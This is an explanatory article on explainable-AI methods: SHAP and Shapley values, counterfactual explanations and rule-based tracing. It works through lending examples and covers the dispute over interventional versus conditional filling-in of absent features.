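# Feature attribution, what-if analysis and logical tracing: how they explain AI decisions and where they stop being reliable

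## What these explanations are and what is expected of them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that develops ways for people to understand why a machine-learning system produced a particular output. Feature attribution, what-if analysis and logical tracing are three families of XAI methods, each of which explains a single decision. If a loan is refused, for example, feature attribution might produce a list of scores, what-if analysis might produce a changed application that would have succeeded, and logical tracing might produce a rule that the application falls under.

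### Models, features and training data

Here, a model is a function that takes a list of input values, called features, and returns a prediction. A lender's model might take income, existing debt and years in the current job, and return a score between 0 and 1. The features of a photograph are its pixels, and those of a text are its words. In their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the model as a function f that turns d features into one number, f(x). They assume nothing about its inner structure, so f may be a deep neural network or a large collection of decision trees.

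A training procedure adjusts such a function until its predictions fit a set of past cases. Those cases follow a pattern, the training distribution, which covers how often each feature value occurs and which values occur together. Many people earn £20,000 a year and some people have mortgages of £900,000, but a lender's records will contain almost nobody with both. An input like that is off-data, meaning that the training distribution almost never produces it. (Many papers call it "off-manifold", after the image of the data as a thin surface inside the space of all possible inputs.) The model still returns a score for such an input, because a function returns something for every input of the right form, but training has done little or nothing to check that score.

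Some models need no separate explanation. If a lender scores applicants by adding points for income and subtracting points for missed payments, a loan officer can work through the sum and see where the score came from. In *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) call these "glass-box" models and prefer them where feasible. For many modern systems, including large language models, nobody knows how to build a version that people can read this way.

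For those systems, people use local post-hoc explanation. "Local" means that the explanation concerns one decision, and "post-hoc" means that a separate procedure produces it after the model is trained. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of such a procedure, which takes the model's function and one input and returns an explanation. Many of these procedures only submit inputs to the model and record its predictions, without examining its internals. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can be wrong about how the model behaves.

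### Three ways to explain one refusal

Suppose a woman applies for a loan. She earns £28,000, owes £9,000 and has been in her job for one year. The bank's model returns a score of 0.35, the bank lends only at 0.5 or above, and it turns her down. (The figures here and in the next three paragraphs are invented.)

Feature attribution gives each feature a score meant to measure how much it contributed to the prediction. If the bank's average applicant scores 0.55, the explanation might list debt at −0.15, short time in the job at −0.10 and income at +0.05. These add up to −0.20, the gap between the applicant's score and the average. SHAP, the best-known family of attribution methods, estimates such scores using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. As Sarpong and Commey point out, dividing up the credit for a prediction is a different task from working out what would happen if somebody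 changed a feature. The −0.15 for debt therefore doesn't mean that clearing her debt would raise the applicant's score by 0.15, though she might well read it that way.

What-if analysis takes up that second task directly by changing the input, running the model again and looking at the result. It usually produces a counterfactual explanation, a changed input on which the model decides differently, and most methods look for one close to the original. Here it might be the same application with debts of £6,000, which the model accepts. The explanation offers the applicant recourse if the change is one she can make herself, such as paying off £3,000, rather than one she can't, such as having been born ten years earlier. The bank can check the explanation by submitting the changed application to the model. But the explanation covers only that one application, so the applicant still does not know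 what the model would do if her income fell while she was paying off the debt.

Logical tracing looks for conditions that are enough to determine the decision. A sufficient reason is a smallest set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. For this applicant, it might be her £9,000 of debt and her one year in the job, if the model refuses everyone with those two values at any income. Showing this requires a proof that covers every possible income, however unusual. An anchor is a looser rule that covers the applicant, and the model makes the same decision for a stated share of the inputs the rule covers. For example, the model might refuse 95% of applicants with debts above £8,000 and less than two years in the job. Tracing decisions through rules dates back to at least the 1970s, when MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the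 hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. A trained neural network contains no such list, so the explanation method has to derive the rule from the function the network computes.

### Who uses them, and how much they check

Financial firms regularly use these methods. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, collected answers from 118 firms. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some explainability method. The two most common were feature importance (72%), which ranks features by their importance to the model overall, and Shapley-based explanation (64%). Yet 46% of firms using or planning to use AI reported only a "partial understanding" of the technology, largely because they had bought models from outside suppliers.

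In a smaller but more detailed survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked researchers and practitioners to describe a recent project that involved an explanation method, and 43 people answered. Nine had used only glass-box models, so the main results cover the other 34. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution, spread over 16 techniques, and 26.5% had used counterfactual explanations. The published results do not list logical tracing as a class of method. Just over half of the 34 had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% because it was popular, and only 29.4% because it had rigorous research behind it.

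Of the 34 survey respondents, 23.5% either did not evaluate whether their explanations were faithful, meaning that they match what the model computes, or assumed that they were. (The questionnaire used the word "correctness".) Most of this group, 14.7% of all respondents, expected the explanations to be correct because they agreed with what the respondent already believed. The other 8.8% had not checked and were not sure. Agreement with prior belief is poor evidence, since a faithful explanation of a model that has learned something silly should surprise the reader. The most common check, which 44.1% used, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This has a similar weakness, because an expert who considers debt a sensible reason to refuse a loan still can't tell whether the model refused for that reason.

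Even so, about three quarters of the respondents found that the methods had helped them significantly or moderately, while 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is small, and 70.6% of it came from universities, so it is better evidence about research practice than about practice in lending departments. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more willing to take part, according to the paper.

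### What an explanation ought to deliver

Researchers seldom state what an explanation is for. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify the claims in 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. By that count, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what explaining a model is meant to achieve. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) had made a similar complaint earlier, in *Position*. They suggested treating an explanation as a statistic of a complicated function and interpreting it as carefully as statisticians interpret any other summary. Just as a town's average income means little until one knows whether it includes children and pensioners, an attribution score means little until one knows which inputs went into it.

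One purpose of these explanations now comes from European law. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision. The judgment itself requires the explanation to cover "the procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A national court could, however, find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a what-if explanation.

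The word "actually" matters in that ruling. The Vienna court that referred the case had observed that Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information showing very good credit standing, although the profiling behind the refusal had rated her not creditworthy. If that is right, the explanation she received was easy to read but unfaithful to the profiling.

Faithfulness is not enough, because an explanation can match the model perfectly and still be useless. Günther and colleagues give the example of an explanation that repeats the prediction, such as "The model refused you because its output was a refusal." They therefore also ask whether an explanation is informative, meaning that it rules out some possible behaviour of the model on other inputs that the prediction does not already rule out. The refusal alone excludes every model that would have accepted this applicant. An informative explanation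 has to exclude more, such as a model that would accept everyone else with her level of debt. How much it excludes depends on what the reader already knew about the model.

### Three models that agree on every training case

A small example shows how hard this can be. A bank records two yes/no features for each applicant. The first, x1, is 1 if the applicant has a permanent job. The second, x2, is 1 if the applicant's salary goes into an account at the bank. In the bank's past records, the two features always agree, with half the applicants at (0,0) and half at (1,1). The bank refused the (0,0) applicants and lent to the (1,1) applicants. Of three possible lending models, model A outputs x1, model B outputs x2, and model C outputs x1 times x2, so C lends only when both features are 1.

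| Applicant (x1, x2) | Share of training data | Model A: x1 | Model B: x2 | Model C: x1 × x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | half | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1) | half | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All three models are right about every past case. Testing them on held-back records would not distinguish them, because those records also contain only (0,0) and (1,1). Yet the models apply three different lending policies. A's decision depends only on the job, B's only on the account, and C requires both. Their decisions differ only for the two kinds of applicant that the bank has never had. Real data are rarely this tidy, but features are often correlated. Günther and colleagues analyse a continuous version of this situation, where every data point lies on the diagonal of a square.

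### Two questions that are easy to confuse

One test of any explanation method is whether it relies on inputs that never occur. To explain a decision about a (1,1) applicant, a method may change one feature, leave the other alone and run the model on (1,0) or (0,1), even if no applicant has those values. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that the default version of SHAP routinely evaluates combinations of features that never arise in practice. The explanation of a decision about an ordinary applicant can then depend on how the model treats applicants who do not exist.

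Whether the explanation predicts what the model will do with new kinds of input is a separate question. Suppose the bank starts advertising to people who bank elsewhere, and applicants with a permanent job and no account, (1,0), now apply every day. This is a distribution shift, a change in the inputs a model receives after training. Model A lends to these applicants, while models B and C reject them. A manager who read explanations of last year's decisions would have wanted to know in advance which would happen.

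Solving the first problem does not solve the second, and in this example it makes the second harder. A method that runs the model only on the realistic inputs (0,0) and (1,1) gets identical outputs from A, B and C, so it cannot show the manager which model the bank has. A method that also tries (1,0) can distinguish A from the other two, but its explanation of an ordinary applicant then depends partly on an output that no past case has tested. Outside knowledge about the model can help identify it. If the manager knew that the model used only one of the two features, the manager could rule out C, and a single trial on (1,0) would show whether the bank was using A or B.

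## How Shapley values divide a prediction among features

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a formula for dividing money that several people have earned together. SHAP and related methods use it to divide a prediction among features.

### Sharing a payout

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, used gloves as an example. Say that one woman owns a left glove and two men own a right glove each. A pair sells for $1 and a single glove for nothing, so the three of them together can earn $1. Now let them enter a room one at a time, in random order, and credit each person with whatever their arrival adds to the amount that the people in the room can earn. The woman adds $1 unless she comes first, which means in four of the six possible orders. Each man adds $1 only if he comes second, straight after her, which happens in one order out of six.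 On average she contributes 2/3 of a dollar and each man 1/6, and these are their Shapley values. (In a competitive market the men would get nothing, since one right glove is always left over.)

For d players, the share of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i, including the empty group. The value function v gives the amount each group can earn by itself, so the second bracket is what player i adds by joining S. The first bracket is a weight equal to the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before player i. Here |S| is the number of players in S, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The members of S can arrive in |S|! orders and the players after i in (d − |S| − 1)! orders, out of d! orders for all d players. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3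 for the group of two.

Shapley proved that only this division satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. The usual list now has four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group earns, less anything that the empty group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Linearity: a player's share of the combined payout of two games is the sum of the player's shares in each game.

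Shapley listed only three axioms because his version of efficiency already covered players who add nothing, as the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics shows.

Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof in their survey. It starts with a game that pays $1 to any group containing all the members of some team, and nothing to other groups. Players outside the team get nothing, by the dummy axiom. The team members split the dollar equally, by symmetry and efficiency. Every other game is a sum of such team games, some with negative amounts, so linearity determines the shares in those games too. In the glove game, the woman and the first man are one team, and the woman and the second man are another. Together, these two team games pay $1 too much when all three players are present, so a third game subtracts $1 from the full group. The woman's share is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, as before.

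Giving up an axiom allows other divisions. The Banzhaf value, for example, gives every group the same weight instead of averaging over orders of arrival. In the glove game, it assigns 3/4 of a dollar to the woman and 1/4 to each man, or $1.25 in total. If it were used to explain a prediction, the features' shares would no longer add up to that prediction.

### From players to features

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the formula to single predictions of any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. The features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

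Earlier general methods hid one feature at a time and recorded how the prediction changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed how this fails for the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two inputs is 1. Hiding either input alone leaves the answer at 1, so both inputs score zero and the answer goes unexplained. Shapley's formula also includes the case where both are hidden. If each hidden input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average answer in that case is 3/4. The two inputs split the remaining 1/4 equally, so each scores 1/8.

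Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that six existing methods all express a prediction as a base value plus one score per feature. They proved that, within this class, only Shapley values have three properties together. The scores and base value add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and the scores are consistent, meaning that a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem takes the value function as given, so it doesn't determine what the model "would predict" when some features are missing.

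A model normally needs a value for every feature, so a program has to put something in the gaps. To score one feature, say the applicant's debt, it works like this:

1. Choose a subset of the other features and keep the applicant's own values for them.
2. Fill in the remaining features, including debt, with substitute values and query the model. Repeat with other substitutes and average the predictions.
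3. Put her real debt back and work out the average again.
4. Subtract the average without her debt from the average with it.
5. Do this for every subset, and average the differences using the weights in the formula.

### The scores for model C

Model C, from the lending example, lends only to applicants with both a permanent job (x1) and an account at the bank (x2). To explain why it lends to an applicant at (1,1), we set each absent feature to 0 or 1 equally often.

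| Features known | Inputs queried | Model C's outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1/4 |
| x1 = 1 | (1,0), (1,1) | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| x2 = 1 | (0,1), (1,1) | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | (1,1) | 1 | 1 |

The two features can be added in either order. If the job is added first, it raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2, a contribution of 1/4. If it is added second, it raises the average from 1/2 to 1, a contribution of 1/2. The job's Shapley value is the mean of the two, 3/8. The same calculation gives the account 3/8. Together they add up to 3/4, the difference between the average of 1/4 and the output of 1.

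For model A, which looks only at the job, the same procedure gives 1/2 to the job and 0 to the account, and for model B the scores are reversed. So the scores distinguish the three models, but only because the program queried (1,0) and (0,1). The scores also depend on which substitute values the program uses. If it draws them from the bank's records, model C's two features get 1/4 each instead of 3/8. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that the most common software packages use this kind of averaging.

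Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, tested a medical version of model C on people. The model puts the risk of a disease at 80 for patients with both fever and cough and at 0 for everyone else, with an average of 20. For a patient with both symptoms, each symptom has a Shapley value of 30. The researchers asked 34 people on a crowdworking site to divide the 60 points above the average between the two symptoms, and an equal split was the most common answer. This is modest evidence that the division seems fair to people, but the researchers did not ask participants to predict the risk for a different patient.

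The same example shows why the formula averages over orders. The Saabas method, an older method for decision trees, uses only the order in which the tree checks the features. This tree checks fever first, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets 40. A second version of the model adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, and its tree checks cough first. Cough matters more in this version, but its Saabas value falls from 40 to 25. Its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

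### Linear and additive models

In some models the features never interact, and the scores become very simple. Suppose that the bank's model from the first example is linear:

score = 0.50 + 0.01 × income − 0.05 × debt + 0.02 × years in job

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds. Let the average applicant earn £23,000, owe £6,000 and have six years in the job, which gives an average score of 0.55. The woman with £28,000, £9,000 and one year scores 0.35. (These figures are invented too.)

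Restoring her real debt changes the average prediction by −0.05 × (9 − 6) = −0.15, whichever features the program has already restored, because the other features contribute the same amount before and after. There is therefore no need to average over different orders. In general, a feature's score is its coefficient times the person's value minus the mean. Her income gets 0.01 × (28 − 23) = +0.05 and her time in the job gets 0.02 × (1 − 6) = −0.10, so the three scores add up to the gap of −0.20. This formula holds if the program picks substitute values independently of the features already restored. If it estimates her debt from her income, some of the credit for debt passes to income.

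The same argument works for any additive model, which is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. Each function can have any shape. For example, the penalty for debt might be zero up to £5,000 and then rise steeply. With the same kind of substitutes, the Shapley value for debt is the debt function's output for this applicant minus its average output. An analyst who plots these Shapley values against debt for many applicants will therefore see the model's debt curve, shifted up or down by a constant.

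Model C is not additive, because the effect of having a job depends on whether the applicant has an account. The job's Shapley value of 3/8 is the average of two effects, 1/4 and 1/2, and someone who sees only the 3/8 can't work out either of them.

### Computing the scores

Each feature is either in a subset or out of it, so d features have 2^d subsets. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and 30 have more than a billion. Each subset needs one query per substitute, so explaining one decision by a 20-feature model with 50 substitutes would take more than 50 million queries. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features.

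The simplest way round this is to sample. Štrumbelj and Kononenko draw a random order and a random substitute input, query the model just before and just after adding the feature in question, and average the differences over many draws. They calculated that getting 99% of the scores within 0.01 of the true value takes at most about 65,000 draws per feature, however many inputs are possible. Most models need far fewer. But each feature needs its own draws, and explaining one prediction of a boosted model on a heart-rhythm dataset with 279 features took more than an hour on their laptop.

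KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the scores at once by regression. Each sampled subset becomes one row of data. The row has a 1 for each feature that is present and a 0 for each that is absent, and the number to be predicted is the model's average output for that subset. With the right weights and every subset included, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weight for a subset of size s is

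(d − 1) / [ (number of subsets of size s) × s × (d − s) ]

With ten features, a subset of one gets 70 times as much weight as a subset of five. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full subsets, so in practice the fit has to match them exactly, which makes the scores add up. In real use, KernelSHAP approximates the scores by sampling a small fraction of the subsets. It needs fewer queries than sampling feature orders because each sampled subset helps to estimate every feature's score.

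TreeSHAP, from the 2018 paper by Lundberg and colleagues, computes exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees. To find the value of one subset of features, a program can start at the top of the tree. If the feature tested at a fork is in the subset, the program follows the applicant's branch. Otherwise it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. TreeSHAP does this for all subsets in a single pass by tracking the proportion of subsets of each size that reach each leaf. This replaces a factor of 2 to the power of the number of features in the running time with the square of the tree's depth. For trees of depth 10 and 100 features, the factor is 100 instead of a number with 31 digits. The method also works for large collections of trees because, by linearity, the scores for a sum of trees are the sums of the scores for each tree. Lundberg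 and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

Researchers are still improving the regression approach for models whose internals they can't access. One popular technique is to query each subset of features together with its complement, the features it leaves out. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explained why this works. If a feature joins a subset S in one order of arrival, then in the reverse order it joins all the other features outside S. When a value function always gives a subset and its complement the same value, whatever the feature adds in one order it subtracts in the reverse order, so its Shapley value is zero. Any value function is the sum of an even part, which takes the same value on complements, and an odd part, which takes opposite values on them. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values,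 and querying in pairs isolates it.

The OddSHAP estimator uses trees to find the most important combinations of features, then fits a regression to the odd part alone. On a cancer dataset with 30 features, using about 2,300 sampled subsets, its mean squared error was 0.0000042, compared with 0.000032 for an improved version of KernelSHAP and 0.00011 for sampling orders. OddSHAP had the best average rank of 11 methods over eight tasks, but RegressionMSR was more accurate on the language and image models. OddSHAP also has little advantage when only a few queries are possible.

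Two other methods use the results of earlier queries to choose which subset to query next. *ShaplEIG* (2026) does this with Bayesian statistics, but it needs so much computation of its own that it suits only models that are slow to query. *ShapleyOG* (2026) cuts that overhead by a factor of up to 1,634. In its benchmark, when each query took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries were enough, it had a lower average error than the leading non-adaptive methods in the same total time.

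Many analysts also rank features by averaging the size of their scores over a whole population. Whitehouse and colleagues worked out how to put confidence intervals on these averages. Their intervals concern how features relate to real outcomes, not how one trained model uses them.

All of these advances reduce sampling error. Fumagalli and colleagues, for instance, measured accuracy against the exact Shapley values under a fixed rule for filling in absent features. If that rule is bad, the scores will be bad too, even with a perfect estimator.

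### What the score measures

A Shapley value is one feature's share of the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, so the applicant's −0.15 for debt does not measure how her score would change if she paid the debt off. In the linear model above, clearing all £9,000 would raise her score by 0.45, three times the size of the attribution, because the attribution compares her debt with the average of £6,000 rather than with zero.

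She could work out the 0.45 if she knew that the model was additive and could see another applicant's explanation. Somebody with no debt would get +0.30 for that feature, and the difference between +0.30 and −0.15 is the effect of clearing her debt. This method fails when features interact. In model C, the job scores +3/8 for an applicant at (1,1) and −3/8 for one at (0,1), a difference of 3/4, but taking the job away from the first applicant changes the output by 1. With "1 OR 1", the scores overstate the effect instead, since each input scores 1/8 but changing either one alone does nothing.

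Even the sign of a Shapley value can mislead. An experiment in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* used a sickness score that is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, if leaving out a symptom means treating the patient as not having it, fever raises the score by 5 when it is added before cough and lowers it by 3 when it is added after. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, +1, and cough's is the same. Curing only the fever would raise the model's score from 2 to 5, though a doctor might take the +1 to mean that it would lower the score.

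## Filling in absent features with inputs the model never saw

A model cannot run with a feature missing, so every program that computes Shapley values needs a rule for filling in the missing values. That rule determines the value function, which Sarpong and Commey describe as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

### Two ways to fill a gap

Interventional filling-in keeps the applicant's known values and takes the unknown ones from past records, without regard to the known ones. Conditional filling-in takes the unknown values only from cases that fit the known ones. In symbols:

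v_int(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

v_cond(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

Here S is the set of known features and R is the set of all the others. x_S is the applicant's own values for the known features, X_R is a randomly chosen record's values for the others, and E is the average over records. The condition after the bar restricts that average to records whose known features match the applicant's. Many papers call interventional filling-in "marginal" or "off-manifold", and conditional filling-in "observational" or "on-manifold". A simpler variant of the interventional rule fills every gap from one fixed reference input, such as an all-black image.

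Suppose an applicant earns £20,000 and the program is calculating the value of knowing only her income. Under the interventional rule, it fills in her other fields from records picked at random from the whole file. If one of those records includes a £900,000 mortgage, the program runs the model on an off-data input that combines that mortgage with an income of £20,000. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, call this splicing. They illustrate it with a handwritten digit that keeps some of its own pixels and takes the rest from other digits. Plots that vary one feature and hold the others fixed can create the same kind of input. The conditional rule would use only records of people who earn about £20,000, few of whom have large mortgages.

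If the features are independent, the two rules give the same scores, because a person's income then gives no information about their mortgage. Otherwise the scores generally differ.

### The three lending models again

Models A, B and C all refuse applicants with neither a permanent job nor an account, (0,0), and lend to applicants with both, (1,1). They differ only in a, the output for applicants with only a permanent job, (1,0), and b, the output for applicants with only an account, (0,1). Model A has a = 1 and b = 0, model B has a = 0 and b = 1, and model C has 0 for both.

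To explain a loan to an applicant at (1,1), let the program fill gaps interventionally, setting each absent feature to 0 or 1 equally often. With neither feature known, the average output is (0 + a + b + 1)/4. With only the job known it is (1 + a)/2, with only the account known it is (1 + b)/2, and with both known it is 1. The job therefore adds (1 + a − b)/4 if it comes first and (1 − b)/2 if it comes second. The mean of those two is its Shapley value, and the account's follows in the same way:

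job: (3 + a − 3b)/8

account: (3 + b − 3a)/8

The program can instead fill gaps conditionally, using only past records that match the known features. Every past applicant with a permanent job also had an account, and vice versa, so once either feature is known, the only matching records are at (1,1), where the output is 1. With neither known, half the records are at (0,0) and the average output is 1/2. The feature added first therefore raises the average from 1/2 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each feature gets 1/4, and a and b do not appear in the calculation.

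| Rule for absent features | Model A (job, account) | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, each feature drawn separately | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 | 3/8, 3/8 |
| Interventional, whole records drawn | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Conditional | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The middle row applies the formula for v_int as written. When both features are absent, the program copies both from the same record, so the starting average is 1/2 and the job's score becomes (1 + a − b)/4. Model C and a model that lends to anyone with a job or an account then get the same scores, 1/4 per feature, because a − b is 0 for both. Drawing the features separately distinguishes the two models, because the second then gets 1/8 per feature.

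In both interventional versions, the explanation depends on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur. Changing b from 0 to 1 in model A would alter no past decision, yet it would lower the job's score from 1/2 to 1/8, or to 1/4 with whole records. Conditional scores would not change. As Frye and colleagues point out, any two models with the same outputs across the data distribution receive the same conditional explanation, because the calculation uses no other outputs. However, conditional scores can credit a feature the model ignores, as in the last row of the table, where model A's account gets as much credit as its job.

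### What the model uses, or what the data imply

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses model A and its two records as its main example against conditional filling-in. Shapley's dummy axiom is supposed to give a useless player nothing, so a score of 1/4 for an unused feature seems to contradict it. The paper resolves this by noting that the axiom is about the value function. Under conditional filling-in, learning about the account raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1 because it reveals that the applicant has a permanent job, so the account is a useful player in that game even though the model never reads it.

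They also make a positive, causal argument, which rests on the difference between an applicant's real circumstances and the numbers in the program's input fields. In the world, income and debt may affect each other or have a common cause, but in the program, someone can overwrite the income field without changing the debt field. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, do(X_S = x_S) denotes setting fields by hand, and for the program's inputs the effect of doing so is exactly the interventional average. Calculating it requires no knowledge of how income affects debt in real life. An interventional score therefore describes what happens when a number in a field changes, which may differ from what happens when a person starts earning more.

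The argument for the conditional average starts from the original definition of SHAP, which used that average and approximated it with the interventional one. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) takes that definition as the target. The value of a subset should be the best guess somebody could make at the prediction from those features alone, and the conditional average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. On this view, KernelSHAP makes an error whenever it treats dependent features as independent. Janzing and colleagues reply that the interventional average was the right quantity all along, so bringing it closer to the conditional average makes it worse.

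Both groups ran simulations, and each group's results favored its own rule. Janzing and colleagues used linear models, including 1,000 small ones fitted to smartphone movement data, and took the correct score to be the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Interventional scores came closer to this than conditional ones. Aas and colleagues simulated three features with varying correlation and computed the exact conditional scores. For a linear model with normally distributed features, ordinary KernelSHAP did worse than all their conditional estimators once the correlation exceeded 0.05. These results don't conflict, because each group measured error against its own rule's answer. They show that the choice of rule matters even for a linear model and at low correlations, but not which rule is right.

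The remaining disagreement is about which question the score should answer. Someone checking whether model A has a rule about accounts wants the account to score zero. But if the question is which facts about past applicants would have let someone predict model A's decisions, there is good reason to credit the account, since it predicts the decisions perfectly in those records.

### Experiments in favour of respecting the data

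Frye and colleagues accept that conditional scores describe the information in each feature more than they describe the model's formula. They mainly object that the interventional rule is a poor way to study even the formula, because it runs the model on inputs where training has not constrained its output, which may be erratic.

Their clearest test uses artificial data with a known answer. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. For 99% of the points, a coin flip decides whether all 20 features lie near 0 or all lie near 1. The remaining 1% are outliers, whose first five features lie near the opposite value from the other 15. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector built from random trees, separated the outliers from the other points with 100% accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if its first five features had the five largest Shapley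 values.

With interventional filling-in, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the features had almost no noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional filling-in had a far lower error rate at every noise level. The interventional errors came from splicing records together. Keeping some features that lie near 0 and filling in the others from a record whose features lie near 1 creates an outlier. The detector then flags inputs that were meant to represent ordinary cases, so the differences between subsets no longer isolate the five odd features.

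This is good evidence that interventional scores can mislead someone asking why a point is unusual. The setting is also close to a best case for the conditional rule, because the researchers knew the distribution that generated the data and could sample from it directly. A defender of the interventional rule could add that the detector does respond to those spliced inputs, so the scores describe its function accurately, even if that information is less useful.

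A second experiment used survey data on drug consumption. A random forest used ten yes/no answers about other drugs to predict whether a person had ever taken LSD, with 82.2% accuracy. There were few enough possible answers that the researchers could fill gaps conditionally, using real respondents who matched. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional scores of the single original forest. Frye and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for this agreement. As a model gets closer to predicting the outcome's true probability, the conditional value of a subset approaches the probability of the outcome given those features alone, whatever formula the model uses. That helps a researcher who wants to learn about drug use, but it is a drawback for an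 auditor who wants to know what this forest does.

In the same experiment, TreeSHAP's scores roughly tracked the interventional ones, even though the method weights each branch by its share of the training cases. It attributed more to the most predictive feature, because trees tend to test such features first. Aas and colleagues also found that TreeSHAP could be highly inaccurate as an estimate of conditional scores.

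Averages over many predictions can also be wrong. Averaging a feature's scores for the correct class is meant to give that feature's share of the model's accuracy. Frye and colleagues trained a network to tell younger from older abalone, a kind of shellfish, using eight physical features, several of them closely correlated weights and lengths. The network was right 78% of the time. Interventional filling-in gave one feature a large negative share, as if the model would do better without it, while the conditional shares were positive. In a smaller artificial example, they traced the negative share to spliced combinations that had more weight in the calculation than in the data.

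On handwritten digits, conditional scores picked out the pen strokes, while interventional scores were fainter and more scattered. Frye and colleagues consider the conditional scores more interpretable. Looking sensible is weak evidence that the scores reflect the network, but the researchers also found that interventional scores came mainly from subsets containing most of the pixels. With fewer real pixels, the spliced image was too unrealistic for the network to make an intelligent prediction. A biased model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs can also make its explanations look harmless.

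### Estimating conditional values

A program can fill in absent features interventionally by copying their values from records. Filling them in conditionally requires the distribution of the absent features given any combination of known ones, and with more than a few features, the records rarely contain enough matches for the known values to estimate this.

Exact matching fails when an applicant's feature values are unique. Suppose no other applicant has the same income, debt or length of employment as the woman whose score was 0.35. Once any one of her features is known, the only matching record is her own, so the average is 0.35. Whichever feature comes first accounts for the whole gap of −0.20 from the average applicant, and the others add nothing. Each of the three features comes first equally often, so each gets about −0.07, regardless of how the model uses them.

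Aas and colleagues tried smoother alternatives. One fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the data. A second, more flexible one kept each feature's own distribution and used the normal only to model how the features depend on one another. A third gave more weight to training cases whose known features were closer to the applicant's. It worked well with up to about three known features but did worse than the other two beyond that, so the researchers also combined it with them.

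Frye and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network to handle absent features. A generative model learns to produce plausible values for them, while a surrogate learns to predict the original model's output directly from only some of the features. They scored each method by the mean squared difference between its value for a subset of features and the original model's actual prediction, so lower scores are better.

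| Data | Interventional splicing | Generative model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug consumption | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

No method can reach zero error, because part of an input doesn't fully determine the prediction. On the drug data, the lowest achievable error was 0.0436, and the surrogate almost reached it. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model as the generative approach. However, each new model needs its own surrogate, while one generative model can serve every model trained on the same data. The table doesn't help settle the wider dispute, because the conditional average minimises this error by definition and interventional filling-in was bound to do worse.

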